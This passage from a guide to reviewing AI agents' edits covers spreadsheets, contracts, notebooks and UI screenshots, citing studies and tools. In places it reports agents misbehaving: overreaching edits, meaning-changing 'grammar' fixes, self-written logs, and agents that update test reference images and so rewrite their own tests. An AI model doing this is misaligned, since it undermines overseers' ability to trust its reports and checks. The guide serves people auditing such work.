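However, the total is now wrong, because it starts at D3 and the new order's amount is in D2. The formula should have changed but didn't, so a comparison can't mark it. The reviewer has to check the ends of any range next to an inserted row. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build financial spreadsheets, checks for this kind of error even when the resulting figure looks plausible.

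### Replacing a formula with its current value

Suppose cell D40 multiplies 12 items by a price of €20 and displays 240. If the agent replaces the formula with the number 240, nothing on the screen changes. *Information and Data Quality in Spreadsheets* (2008) describes a simple way to compare two sheets by filling a third with formulas that test whether each pair of cells is equal, then searching for `FALSE`. Here every test would return `TRUE`, so the search would miss the replacement.

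The mistake appears when someone raises the price to €25. The amount should become €300 but stays at €240, so the total is €60 too low. A comparison of formulas shows the problem immediately, because a typed number now splits the block of formulas from D2 to D501 in two.

### Tools that compare workbooks

*An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets* (2009) describes DiffXL, a method that stores each sheet as a list of rectangles, each containing either one relative formula or no formulas, then compares the lists and estimates how risky the differences are. In *SheetDiff* (2010), Chambers, Erwig and Luckey concentrated on presenting the changes concisely. They built a prototype and tried it on several pairs of spreadsheets. They also had other uses in mind, such as reconciling two people's versions or turning several spreadsheets into one template.

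Microsoft's Spreadsheet Compare is easier to obtain, although it is available only with certain business editions of Excel for Windows, according to Microsoft's *Compare two versions of a workbook by using Spreadsheet Compare*. It compares two workbooks cell by cell and colors the differences by type, such as typed values, formulas, named ranges and formats. It also compares macros line by line. According to *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare*, it can look for totals typed in by hand, which would help with the second example.

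For the first example, Spreadsheet Compare has a "system generated changes" category, which covers formulas that Excel rewrote after an insertion or deletion. *Excel 2013 Spreadsheet Inquire* (2013), a user's review, found that these changes appeared in the results only after the user turned on an option. Leaving them out removes 500 distracting entries, but also the entry for the total, the only formula that needed attention.

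### How many errors people catch

In the best-known experiment on spreadsheet inspection, from 1999, Raymond Panko had students look for errors alone and then in groups of three. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that individuals found 63 percent of the errors and groups found 83 percent. The students did worse on long formulas.

Groups did better only because their members pooled what each had already found alone. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) supports this explanation. Its participants all worked alone, and the researchers then combined the results for every possible group of three. These hypothetical groups corrected 81 percent of the errors on average. Two or three reviewers can therefore work separately and merge their lists of errors without meeting.

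Pooling reviewers' findings has limits because people tend to miss the same errors. If three people each found 63 percent of the errors independently, together they would find about 95 percent (1 − 0.37³), but Panko measured 83 percent. Experience may not help much either. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes two studies by Galletta and colleagues in which experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones, though accountants did slightly better than business students.

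Inspection is also slow. Panko's students took about 45 minutes to inspect a sheet with about 20 unique formulas, or a little over two minutes per formula. At that pace, an agent's workbook with 100 unique formulas would take 3 hours and 45 minutes. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) recommends the same two-hour limit per session as Fagan, so the inspection would need at least two sessions. Grouping copied formulas saves a lot of time because 500 copies count as one formula.

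No published experiment seems to have measured how many errors reviewers find in an agent's edits to a spreadsheet. The closest study is *TEN* (2025), in which 21 spreadsheet users corrected tables that an AI had extracted. But the person running each session gave hints when participants missed a crucial error, so the results don't show how many errors they would have found without help.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with an agent. Their Excel agent, Pista, pauses after each important step and shows the formula, the data it uses and an explanation. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used Pista for one task and, for another, a plain version that made all its edits at once and wrote a summary.

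| Mean per session | Pista | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Issues noticed | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Details mentioned in participants' explanations | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The last row counts mentions of, for example, a step, a formula, a particular cell or a mistake by the agent, without checking whether participants were right. That difference was statistically significant, so pausing seems to help people understand the edits. The evidence on finding errors is much weaker, because the researchers reported no significant difference in issues noticed and nobody knew how many issues existed. One participant said that trusting Pista more made thorough checking feel less necessary.

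Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part while the agent works, and that better review afterwards is not enough. Their experiment can't establish this, because neither version gave participants a comparison of the workbook before and after the agent's changes. They also propose such a comparison, a "semantic diff" that would show one formula and its explanation instead of 500 highlights when an agent fills 500 cells.

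### Software that looks for inconsistent formulas

Some tools check a single version for errors by looking for formulas that don't fit their surroundings. *ExceLint* (2019) presents an Excel tool that flags formulas breaking up otherwise regular rectangles, such as one row of a column that adds where the others multiply. On 70 workbooks, its median precision (the share of flags that were real errors) and median detection rate were both 100 percent, and it took about five seconds per workbook. These results come from the tool's developers, and a median of 100 percent still allows poor results on nearly half of the workbooks.

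Agents may also make errors that such a tool can't detect. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) warns that AI may reduce typing slips but introduce systematic errors. If an agent leaves the discount out of all 500 amounts, they are all wrong, but the column is consistent. A person who reads the formula once and compares it with the request has a good chance of noticing the omission.

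A language model can make that comparison too. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) gave 20 models a sheet with 12 planted errors. The weakest found 2 and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all 12. Current models are stronger, but a test on one small sheet is weak evidence of how well a model would check a workbook with many connected tabs.

### How spreadsheet agents show their edits

Agents have had the most trouble with those connections. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (June 2026) found that models were moderately good at editing individual cells but struggled to keep related cells consistent. Claude for Excel scored highest of four spreadsheet products on 30 hard tasks, at 15.4 percent. Excel has since gained newer models, which probably do better.

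Copilot edits the open workbook directly by default, but users can choose to review a plan first, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*. While Copilot works, Excel highlights the changed cells and puts a green mark on the tabs of changed sheets. These marks disappear when Copilot's turn ends, according to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)*, so they are gone by the time many people would start their review.

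After that, the best record is the Show Changes pane, which lists who changed each cell, when, and what it contained before. The November release notes in Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describe a version for early testers that groups Copilot's edits into summary cards. Users can also ask Copilot what it changed. Either way, Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* warns that some edits may be missing because Excel doesn't track every feature. For data cleaning, Copilot now proposes fixes and lets the user choose which to apply.

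Anthropic's Excel add-in highlights every cell it updates and adds explanatory comments, according to *Use Claude for Excel*. It can also log its actions on a separate tab. The agent writes this log itself, so the log needs the same checking as any other change summary. The add-in warns users before it overwrites data. Anthropic advises against relying on it for audit-critical calculations without verification.

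OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* leaves more of the reviewing to the user. It recommends asking for a plan that names the tabs and ranges, then for a list of exactly what changed. It also recommends duplicating important files first, but describes no built-in view for comparing the two versions.

Highlights show where an agent made an edit, but not what the old formula was or which other cells should have changed. For important work, keeping a copy of the original file and comparing the two versions with a separate tool is therefore safer.

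### Comparing tables with thousands of changed rows

A data table, such as an export from a database, may have no formulas, but an agent can change thousands of its rows at once. A diff program first matches the rows by a key, which is a column or combination of columns that identifies each row. It treats a row whose key appears only in the old table as a deletion, and one whose key appears only in the new table as an addition. When a key appears in both tables, the program compares the two rows column by column. Because it matches rows by key instead of position, it doesn't report a change when the table has only been sorted.

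Suppose an agent has to remove duplicates from a table of 10,000 orders and put all the dates in one format. The reviewer uses the order number as the key and finds that 100 rows, totaling €12,000, repeat an earlier order.

| | Old table | Expected | New table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,880 |
| Different order numbers | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,880 |
| Missing dates | 40 | 40 or fewer | 310 |
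| Total amount | €1,250,000 | €1,238,000 | €1,235,500 |

The agent has deleted 20 orders that weren't duplicates. The reviewer can check whether they explain the whole gap in the total:

new total = old total − deleted rows + added rows + changes to amounts in matched rows

If the 20 orders add up to €2,500, they account for the whole total. The reviewer should also look at some of the 100 supposed duplicates. If two rows with the same order number list different products, they are separate items, and the key should combine order number and product.

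Matching totals don't prove that the rows are right, since swapping two customers' amounts leaves the sum unchanged. Totals for each customer or month catch more of these errors.

The missing dates show why it helps to compare how values are distributed in each column. For numbers, the reviewer can compare the minimum, median, maximum and number of blanks. For categories, they can compare how often each one occurs. Here the agent may have read the dates with the month first. That would leave 25/03/2026 blank, because there is no month 25, but it would change 03/04/2026 from 3 April to 4 March without an error.

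About 60 percent of dates fall after the 12th of the month, so with 270 new blanks, the agent probably misread about 450 dates. Roughly 160 of these would now be valid dates but wrong. A reviewer who checks 60 random rows would have about a 38 percent chance of seeing none of them. A program can instead convert every old date, reading the day first, and list the rows where the agent's result differs.

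### A review procedure

*DUET* (2026) includes instructions for an AI that grades spreadsheet agents, and they suit human reviewers too. The grader has to compare the output with the original cell by cell, work out the expected answer where possible, and not rely on the agent's summary. Combined with the checks above, this gives the following procedure:

1. **Save a copy before the agent starts.** Afterwards, recalculate both versions.
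2. **Compare the formulas in relative notation.** Include hidden sheets, named ranges and macros. If no comparison tool is available, turn on Excel's R1C1 reference style and display the formulas, so that any cell that differs from its neighbors stands out.
3. **Match each block of edits to the request.** Read its formula once, and take more time over long ones.
4. **Look for typed numbers where there used to be formulas.**
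5. **Check the ranges next to inserted or deleted rows.** Make sure that subtotals add up to the totals, and resolve any error values or cell warnings.
6. **Change an input on a spare copy.** If a price goes up by €5 for an order of 12 items, the total should rise by €60. If it doesn't, a formula is missing or a range is wrong.
7. **For data tables, match the rows by key.** Account for every added or deleted row, then compare the totals and distributions.
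8. **For an important workbook, have two or three people check it separately and combine their findings.**

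## Reviewing tracked changes in prose and contracts

A reviewer has to judge each edit to a contract by reading it, because a contract can't be tested like a spreadsheet, by changing an input and checking the total. Lawyers usually work from a redline, a document that shows insertions and deletions against an earlier version. A redline can come from comparing two files or from tracked changes, which may omit some edits.

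### Why tracked changes can be incomplete

With Track Changes on, Word records each insertion and deletion, along with the editor's name and the time. With it off, Word doesn't mark edits. People who return unmarked edits aren't necessarily being dishonest. Legal Office Guru's *Compare vs. Combine* notes that some people don't know how to use Track Changes or are wary of it, and just send back a revised file. An agent that edits the file with a script may also leave no tracked changes.

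A computed comparison ignores this history and compares the text of the two files, so it catches edits whether or not anyone tracked them. Word's Compare command shows the result in a third document and leaves the other two unchanged, according to Microsoft's *Compare document differences using the legal blackline option*. Google Docs has a similar command, as well as a suggesting mode that works like Track Changes. A comparison can't show who made each edit or when, so tracked changes are still useful.

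Suppose a supplier sends a customer a contract and gets it back with three tracked changes (an invented example, like the others about contracts below). The customer has also extended the payment period from 30 to 60 days with tracking off. If the supplier reviews only the three marked edits, they will sign a contract that pays them a month later. The following procedure prevents this:

1. **Keep an untouched copy of the version sent.**
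2. **Look for untracked edits.** Reject all the tracked changes in a spare copy of the returned file, then compare it with the sent version. If the sent version was clean, the two should match, and any difference is an edit that nobody tracked.
3. **Compare the returned file itself with the sent version.** Word treats pending tracked changes as accepted, so this redline contains both kinds of edit. The options for tables, headers and footnotes should stay on, because prices are often in a table.
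4. **Read the clean text from beginning to end**, without any marks.

### Where word-level comparison misleads

A word-level comparison works like a line-based diff, but matches words instead of lines. Microsoft Word can also compare single characters, but then it marks only one digit when 30 days changes to 60.

The marks become hard to read when someone has rewritten a sentence. In the notation that Git uses for word-level diffs, square brackets enclose removed words and curly brackets enclose added ones:

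```
The [-Supplier-]{+goods+} shall [-deliver-]{+leave+} the [-goods-]{+warehouse+}
within 30 days of the order.
```

The supplier used to have 30 days to deliver the goods, and now the goods only have to leave the warehouse by then, though the edit looks like three small changes of wording. Both sentences contain "shall" and "the" in the same order, so the program left those words unmarked, and this splits the new sentence into fragments. When a sentence has several marks, it is easier to read the whole old sentence and then the whole new one.

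### A moved clause with one changed word

Moved text causes the same problem in contracts as in code. Suppose a supplier moves a 180-word clause about defective goods from section 4 to section 9 and changes one "shall" to "may". A comparison that doesn't recognize the move marks 180 words as deleted and 180 as inserted, so "shall" and "may" are marked the same way as the 358 words that didn't change.

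Readers are also poor at noticing this kind of change. In eye-tracking experiments on proofreading, people detected wrong words less often than misspellings. They also missed more errors in function words, such as "shall" and "may", than in content words.

The solution is to paste the old and new clauses into two separate files and compare those. The result has a single change, near the beginning:

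```
The Supplier [-shall-]{+may+} repair or replace defective goods at its own expense
```

The customer could previously insist on a repair or replacement, but now the supplier can choose whether to offer one. Word's comparison has a setting that marks moves, but it may not recognize a moved clause whose wording has also changed.

For years, Wikipedia's volunteers struggled to spot edits inside moved paragraphs. Lea_WMDE (2016), in *Show changes in moved text chunks (C++)*, asked for a fix because people always had to read these paragraphs in full to make sure nothing else had changed. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organization that supports Wikipedia, later helped to change the diff so that arrows mark a moved paragraph and colors mark the edits inside it. Its developers had to decide how much a paragraph can change and still count as the same one, and any such limit will be wrong for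 some edits. Splitting a paragraph can also make edits hard to see. In one case reported on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where developers track such problems, a split obscured the fact that someone had replaced "at" with a vulgar word.

Moving a clause can change its effect even if its wording stays the same. If a clause granting a right to repair moves into section 9, and that section applies only to orders above €10,000, customers with smaller orders lose that right. Moving a clause can also renumber others, so that a typed reference to "clause 7" now points to the wrong one. The comparison won't mark that reference, because its text hasn't changed.

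### How a definition changes clauses that have no marks

Contracts define terms once and use them throughout, so one edit can alter many clauses. Suppose a customer pays €100,000 a year under a three-year contract, and the supplier edits one definition:

```
"Fees" means the sums payable under this Agreement {+in its first year+}.
```

| Clause, with no marks | Old effect | New effect |
|---|---|---|
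| The Supplier's liability is limited to the Fees | Up to €300,000 | Up to €100,000 |
| A Customer who ends the contract early pays 10 percent of the Fees | €30,000 | €10,000 |

The edit makes the customer worse off if the supplier causes serious damage, but better off if the customer wants to leave early. A reviewer can't judge the edit from the definition alone. The reviewer should search for every use of a changed term, including in other definitions, as a programmer searches for the callers of a changed function.

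### Experiments on reviewing AI edits to text

People can miss errors even in clearly marked edits. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) tested InkSync, a text editor that shows an AI's suggestions as insertions and deletions within the document and lets the writer accept or dismiss each one. In one study, 35 people adapted emails for a fictional travel agency, with about five minutes per email. The researchers instructed the model, GPT-4, to include subtle factual errors in every other reply.

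Participants worked on one email with only the markup. While they worked on another, InkSync also warned them when a suggestion added new information and offered web searches to check it.

| Mean per session | Markup only | Markup, warnings and searches |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

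The paper's introduction describes the benefit as a 44 percent reduction in the inaccurate edits accepted, but the number accepted fell by only about 26 percent. In a later audit, participants checked finished emails in which InkSync had highlighted all the AI's text. They found about half of the errors the writers had let through (29.5/56.5), bringing the total caught in the two stages to 73 percent of all errors.

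The warnings were possible because GPT-4 could detect when an edit added information, even if it couldn't verify it. Its labels matched the researchers' for 97.5 percent of 200 edits. A similar warning could help with contracts, where every added fact or condition needs a reason.

InkSync's results show that markup is not enough, but not whether it helps or hinders, because every group in the study had it. The errors were also about places such as Madagascar, so readers couldn't check them by looking at the email. No published experiment seems to have compared how many errors in meaning people find with and without visible marks. Marks could plausibly hinder readers by breaking sentences into fragments and drawing attention away from unmarked clauses.

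Clean text also carries a risk, because fluent writing seems to reassure people. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They changed the AI-written abstracts less than the human-written ones, and felt more confident in their edits when an abstract read smoothly. Reading the tracked changes and then the clean text is a sensible precaution, although nobody has tested that combination.

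An instruction to correct only the grammar does not make review unnecessary. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three small models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, using feedback from human experts. The models' edits changed the meaning significantly even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. The researchers measured meaning by converting each essay into a list of numbers, which may also reflect style. But one of their examples is clear:

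```
since the [-perks-]{+drawbacks+} do not outweigh the [-persistent cons-]{+benefits+}
```

The student thought the disadvantages were greater. The "grammar edit" reversed this but kept the conclusion that America is not ready for self-driving cars, so the sentence no longer made sense.

### How documents degrade over many edits

Errors can also build up when people hand the same document to a model repeatedly without checking it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. The researchers gave each model an editing task and then its reverse. For example, a model had to split a charity's accounts into separate files by expense type, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers could measure the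 damage without writing a correct answer for every task.

They repeated this for ten round trips, or 20 edits, and scored how well each final document matched the original. A score of 100 means that nothing of substance changed. The table gives the three best models, and counts a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip as a large failure:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure by edit 20 |
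|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |

Large failures accounted for more than 80 percent of the damage these models did, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in the first few edits has little assurance about later ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader may notice because the document is shorter, while the best models mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it.

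Models did more damage to longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of about 10,000. Most models edited Python code without loss, so good results with code don't predict how well a model will edit a contract.

These figures probably overstate the risk with current models, since the newest model tested came out in March 2026, and OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months. The tasks also required extensive restructuring, which is harder than changing a few clauses. It is better to compare the latest version with the last one that a person approved, because a comparison with the previous edit alone won't reveal damage from earlier rounds.

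### How assistants propose edits to contracts

Microsoft's Copilot can edit Word documents with tracked changes, a feature that reached general release in June 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). Neowin's *Microsoft Word's Copilot just got much smarter at handling complex edits* reports that users can turn tracking on through Copilot itself. Users may want to check that tracking is on before making a request.

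Copilot's Legal Agent reviews a contract clause by clause against a playbook, an organization's list of preferred terms. It proposes redlines beside the document, and clicking "Accept" inserts them as tracked changes, according to Microsoft's *Get started with the Legal Agent*. Someone therefore still has to review each tracked change before it becomes final. Other legal products, such as Spellbook, also propose redlines inside Word.

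Users can add the agent's comments one at a time or all at once. When Menard added them in *How to Use the Copilot Legal Agent to Redline Documents in Word*, they appeared under Menard's own name. A colleague who opens the file can't tell which comments a person wrote, so a team that wants to know has to keep its own record. Microsoft (2026) also suggests asking Copilot to put a summary of pending changes and open questions at the top of the document. The team has to delete this summary before sending the file to the other side, because it could reveal the team's doubts.

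Failures in two research systems show what to check in an AI's redline. In *RCBSF* (2026), an agent that revised risky clauses often changed unrelated clauses with similar keywords when its instructions didn't include the exact text to revise. The system in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) had trouble recognizing the significance of small changes to budgets and milestone dates. A reviewer should therefore compare every amount, date and time limit separately, even if an AI has already checked the contract.

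An edit can also be wrong without containing invented facts. *In With the Old* (2026) describes a model that added missing details to legal texts after asking the user about them. None of the resulting texts contained invented facts, but only 20 percent of the employment contracts followed the drafting instructions, compared with 80 percent of the sale contracts.

Lawyers remain responsible for such errors. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that a lawyer who relies on an AI tool's output without appropriate independent checking could violate the duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. Microsoft's *Copilot for Legal* warns users not to treat the output as a substitute for qualified legal judgment. Neither document sets a minimum check, such as reading every unmarked clause, so a firm has to write its own rule.

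### Small edits or a full rewrite

A small edit is easier to review because most of the approved text stays the same. Models often change more than necessary. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found this with code, where GPT-5.5 at its high setting made over four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. Reviewers can reasonably expect the same with prose and ask for the fewest possible edits.

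A better safeguard is to have the model return a list of edits, each with the exact words to replace and the new words. A program then applies the list and can't alter anything else. InkSync works this way and discards any edit whose original words aren't in the document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville found that giving models tools for editing files did not reduce the damage, but the models still often wrote out files in full, so the result is weak evidence about this method.

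Small edits can still depend on one another, as hunks in a code diff can. If a reviewer accepts an edit that uses a new defined term in one clause but rejects the edit that defines it, the contract will contain an undefined term.

After a full rewrite, the redline marks almost everything and is of little use. Some people then skip the comparison. In a survey of 64 workers by Laban and colleagues, 17 percent said they copied an AI's new version of a document in full. A rewrite may still be worthwhile if the old text is badly organized, but the reviewer has to read it as a new document.

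For a contract, the reviewer can list every obligation, right, amount, deadline and exception in the old version, then find each one in the new version. Anything missing or added needs an explanation. If that would take too long, it is better to reject the rewrite and ask for separate edits to the clauses that need them.

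## Comparing notebooks, images, slides and user interfaces

A redline works because a program can match words. When an agent redraws a chart or restyles a web page, the reviewer often has to compare two pictures by eye, and people can miss large differences.

### Three ways to show a visual difference

Gleicher, Albers and colleagues (2011), in *Visual comparison for information visualization*, surveyed tools for comparing data and found three basic designs, which some tools combine:

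| Design | What the reviewer sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Both versions, next to each other | The reviewer has to remember one while looking at the other |
| Overlaid | Both versions in the same place, for example with one half transparent | Clutter, unless the versions are similar |
| Difference drawn | What changed, for example with altered pixels in red | Little or no context |

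Side by side is the most common layout for comparison. L'Yi, Jo and Seo (2020), in *Comparative Layouts Revisited*, counted it in 106 of 245 examples from 127 papers. Researchers in those papers commonly considered drawing the difference itself the best way to show a particular relationship, but only 15 of the papers tested designs on users, and some of their results conflict. In one experiment, people found the largest difference between two bar charts more easily when the display switched between them in one place than when they were side by side. In another, switching between network diagrams led to inaccurate comparisons.

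Adding a drawn difference to the original charts improved participants' performance in some of the experiments. A reviewer can use the drawn difference to find where to look, then judge the change in the originals. However, the participants were comparing charts, not deciding whether to accept someone's edits.

### Why people miss large changes

Psychologists call the failure to notice a visible change "change blindness". Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, demonstrated it with 48 color images of real scenes. Each had a second version in which one object or area had moved, changed color, appeared or disappeared. The two versions alternated, with a blank gray field shown for 80 milliseconds between them, until the viewer spotted the change.

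Viewers took 4.7 seconds on average to find changes to things that other people had mentioned when describing the scene. They took 10.9 seconds for things that nobody had mentioned, even though those changes covered a larger area. Some changes took about 50 seconds to find. Without the blank screens between the images, viewers needed only 0.9 seconds.

A change in one spot normally looks like a small movement, which draws the eye. The blank screens between images made the whole display flicker and hid that movement, so viewers had to search one object at a time. Showing each image for longer without interruption made no significant difference. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people notice a change only in what they are attending to at the time.

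A side-by-side view doesn't provide the movement signal either, because the two versions are in different places. The reviewer has to look at part of one picture, remember it and find the same part in the other. It is better to show both versions at the same size in the same place and switch between them without a blank frame or loading delay.

Naming the changed object beforehand helped viewers find the change much faster, but naming a different object didn't help. An agent's summary might likewise help a reviewer find a chart's new title but not a new scale on its axis. The viewers also knew that every scene contained a change, whereas a reviewer usually doesn't know whether there is one.

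### Comparing notebooks cell by cell

A computational notebook combines pieces of code, called cells, with the tables and charts they produce. Data analysts use notebooks to try out ideas, since they can run the cells in any order. Jupyter, the best-known notebook system, saves each notebook as one text file. For each code cell, the file contains the code, its output and an execution count, which shows when the cell last ran relative to the others.

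This makes line-based diffs hard to read. Suppose an agent changes one condition and runs the notebook again (an invented example, shortened):

```diff
-   "execution_count": 4,
+   "execution_count": 11,
...
-      "image/png": "iVBORw0KGgoAAAANSUhEUgAAAk...
+      "image/png": "iVBORw0KGgoAAAANSUhEUgAAAj...
...
-    "high = readings[readings > 35]\n",
+    "high = readings[readings >= 35]\n",
```

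Only the last pair of lines contains code. The middle pair is a chart stored as text, and a 45 KB image stored this way takes up 60,000 characters. Rerunning the notebook can also change the execution counts of many cells that nobody edited.

Jupyter's *Diffing and merging notebooks* describes how the free tool nbdime compares notebooks by their structure. The tool first aligns the cells. Cells need only be roughly equal to match, so an edited cell still lines up with its old version. The tool then compares the code and outputs in each matched pair. For the example above, the command `nbdiff-web main agent-branch analysis.ipynb` opens the comparison in a browser, where the charts appear as pictures.

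A moved notebook cell appears as a deletion and an addition, which can hide an edit inside it. As with a moved clause, the reviewer can compare the old and new versions separately. The reviewer also needs to check the new position, because the cell may now run before the code that prepares its data.

### Outputs that don't come from the code shown

A notebook can display a result that its current code would not produce. *FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scientist who plots air pollution readings. One cell corrects the readings by multiplying them by 1.8 and overwrites the originals. The scientist then changes 1.8 to 1.85 and reruns the cell, which multiplies the already corrected readings, so the total factor is 3.33 (1.8 × 1.85). A raw reading of 12 appears in the plot as 40 instead of about 22.

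The notebook diff shows a small correction to one number and a new plot. Both look plausible, but the plot is wrong, and rerunning its cell reproduces the error. Only rerunning the whole notebook from the top, with the original data, produces the correct plot.

Notebooks often fail such a test. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) cites a study by Pimentel and colleagues of more than 1.4 million notebooks on GitHub. Only 25 percent of the valid ones ran without errors, and 5 percent gave their original results. According to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), a follow-up study raised the rate of reproduced results from 4.90 to 15.04 percent by trying other cell orders. Many of the remaining failures may have had other causes, such as missing packages or random numbers, so these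 figures don't show how many results were wrong.

Freund and colleagues built FlowBook, a tool that blocks cells like the one with the correction factor. Its main rule is that a cell may not overwrite data that it or an earlier cell reads. In 61 notebooks from the data science site Kaggle, the tool flagged 203 cells. For 62 percent of them, running cells again changed a visible result. This shows how easily a notebook can go wrong, but it doesn't show that the saved results were wrong. An AI agent repaired all 203 cells, for example by storing corrected values in a new column. A reviewer can also look for such overwrites by eye.

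Execution counts provide a quick but weak check. After a clean run from the top they read 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gaps suggest that someone ran cells again or deleted them. But an agent can edit the file without running it, which leaves an old output and an orderly count under new code. A more reliable procedure is:

1. Compare the code with the request, cell by cell.
2. Run the agent's notebook from top to bottom in a new session, and save the result as a separate file. `jupyter nbconvert --to notebook --execute analysis.ipynb --output rerun.ipynb` does both.
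3. Compare the submitted notebook with the rerun. Dates and random numbers can explain some differences, but any others mean that the saved results don't match the code.
4. Compare the rerun's results with those of the last approved version, using the same data. *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) found that people often needed such comparisons but lost the old output whenever they ran a cell again, so the old file is worth keeping.

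If a full run takes hours, running the notebook on a smaller dataset will still expose many of these problems. No published experiment seems to have measured how many errors reviewers find in notebook diffs, with or without a rerun.

### How pixel comparison decides that two images differ

Programs can compare two images by checking each pixel against the one in the same position. Teams use this method to test user interfaces, by comparing a new screenshot with an approved reference image. Playwright's *SnapshotAssertions*, part of the manual for a browser testing tool, describes two kinds of limit:

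- The color threshold, from 0 to 1, sets how much a pixel's color has to change before the pixel counts as different. The default is 0.2.
- The pixel limit sets how many different pixels the test tolerates, either as a number or as a share of the image.

The color threshold filters out slight variations, such as those from resaving a photograph as a JPEG, but it can also hide real changes. By the formula in pixelmatch, the comparison library that Playwright uses, a white background can turn light gray (`#DDDDDD`) at the default setting without any pixel counting as different.

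The pixel limit has a similar problem. camoa's *Threshold Tuning*, a personal guide, suggests tolerating 0.1 percent for full-page screenshots. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 2,073,600 pixels, so the test ignores up to 2,073 different ones. Suppose an account page displays a balance of −€1,200, and one of two things happens:

| Change | Different pixels | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| The minus sign, 10 pixels wide and 2 high, disappears | 20 | Pass |
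| The page moves down by one pixel, including a thin dividing line 1,500 pixels wide | At least 3,000 | Fail |

The line alone accounts for 3,000 changed pixels, because it disappears from one row and appears in the next. The test therefore rejects a shift that nobody would notice but accepts a page that shows a customer's debt as savings.

A stricter limit for the whole page would catch the missing minus sign, but it would also raise more false alarms. Testing important parts separately is better. In a screenshot of only the balance, 120 by 30 pixels, a 0.1 percent limit allows just three pixels to change, so the missing minus sign fails the test.

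### Perceptual measures and page structure

Perceptual measures are designed to score the differences a person would notice. A common one, SSIM (structural similarity), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in the two images, then averages the scores. camoa's *Pixelmatch Tuning Recipes* recommends such measures when operating systems draw the same letters differently.

A map of the local scores is more useful than their average, which can still hide a small change. With windows of 11 by 11 pixels, the missing minus sign affects about 240 of roughly two million windows. Even if all 240 scores fell from 1 to 0, the average would drop by only about 0.0001.

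A program can also compare the structure of a page. A browser turns the page's code into a tree of elements, such as headings, buttons and table cells. Comparing the old tree with the new one shows that the balance changed from "−€1,200" to "€1,200", even if only a few pixels differ. A one-pixel shift doesn't affect the comparison.

This method misses many changes in appearance. A new style rule can turn text white on a white background, or put an image on top of a button, without changing the tree. The tree also doesn't contain words that are part of a picture. Structure and pixels therefore complement each other, and a reviewer can check an interface in this order:

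1. Capture both versions with the same browser, window size, fonts, data and date.
2. Compare the text and structure, especially amounts, labels, links and buttons.
3. Look at the drawn pixel difference and find a reason for each marked area. If the whole page has shifted, compare smaller parts.
4. Switch between the two full screenshots in the same place.
5. Open states that the screenshots leave out, such as error messages, menus and narrow screens.
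6. Inspect every changed reference image. Hyperping, a monitoring company, warns in its guide that updating these images without review can approve a real fault. An agent that updates them itself has in effect rewritten the test.

For a single image, such as a logo, the reviewer can check the dimensions and transparency first, then go straight to steps 3 and 4. Pixelmatch can compare only images of equal size, as camoa points out, and resizing one of them creates false differences.

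The order is based on what each method can miss. There seem to be no experiments on how many defects reviewers find with pixel differences, structural comparisons or plain screenshots.

### Matching slides between two versions

Suppose a presentation has slides on sales, costs and the outlook, and an agent inserts a summary before them. A comparison by slide number would compare the summary with sales, sales with costs and costs with the outlook, so every slide would look rewritten. The program has to match the old slides to the new ones before comparing their contents, as it does with the rows of a spreadsheet.

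In *Comparing and managing multiple versions of slide presentations* (2006), Drucker, Petschnigg and Agrawala proposed a general framework for computing similarities and differences between slides. They used it to build a tool that shows how several presentations are related and lets people merge changes from different authors.

PowerPoint gives each slide an internal number that stays the same when the slide moves, so a program can easily match a moved slide to its earlier version. But if an agent deletes a slide and builds a replacement, the replacement has a new number, and the program has to match the two slides by their words or appearance.

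Within each matched pair, the program can compare three things:

- **Text.** A word-level comparison works as it does for a contract. Draftable, a commercial comparison tool, marks deleted words with a red strikethrough and added ones with a blue underline. The speaker notes need the same comparison.
- **Position.** The file records where each object is and how large it is, so a program can report that a logo moved 5 millimeters. The reviewer still has to look at the slide to see whether text now overlaps something or runs off the edge.
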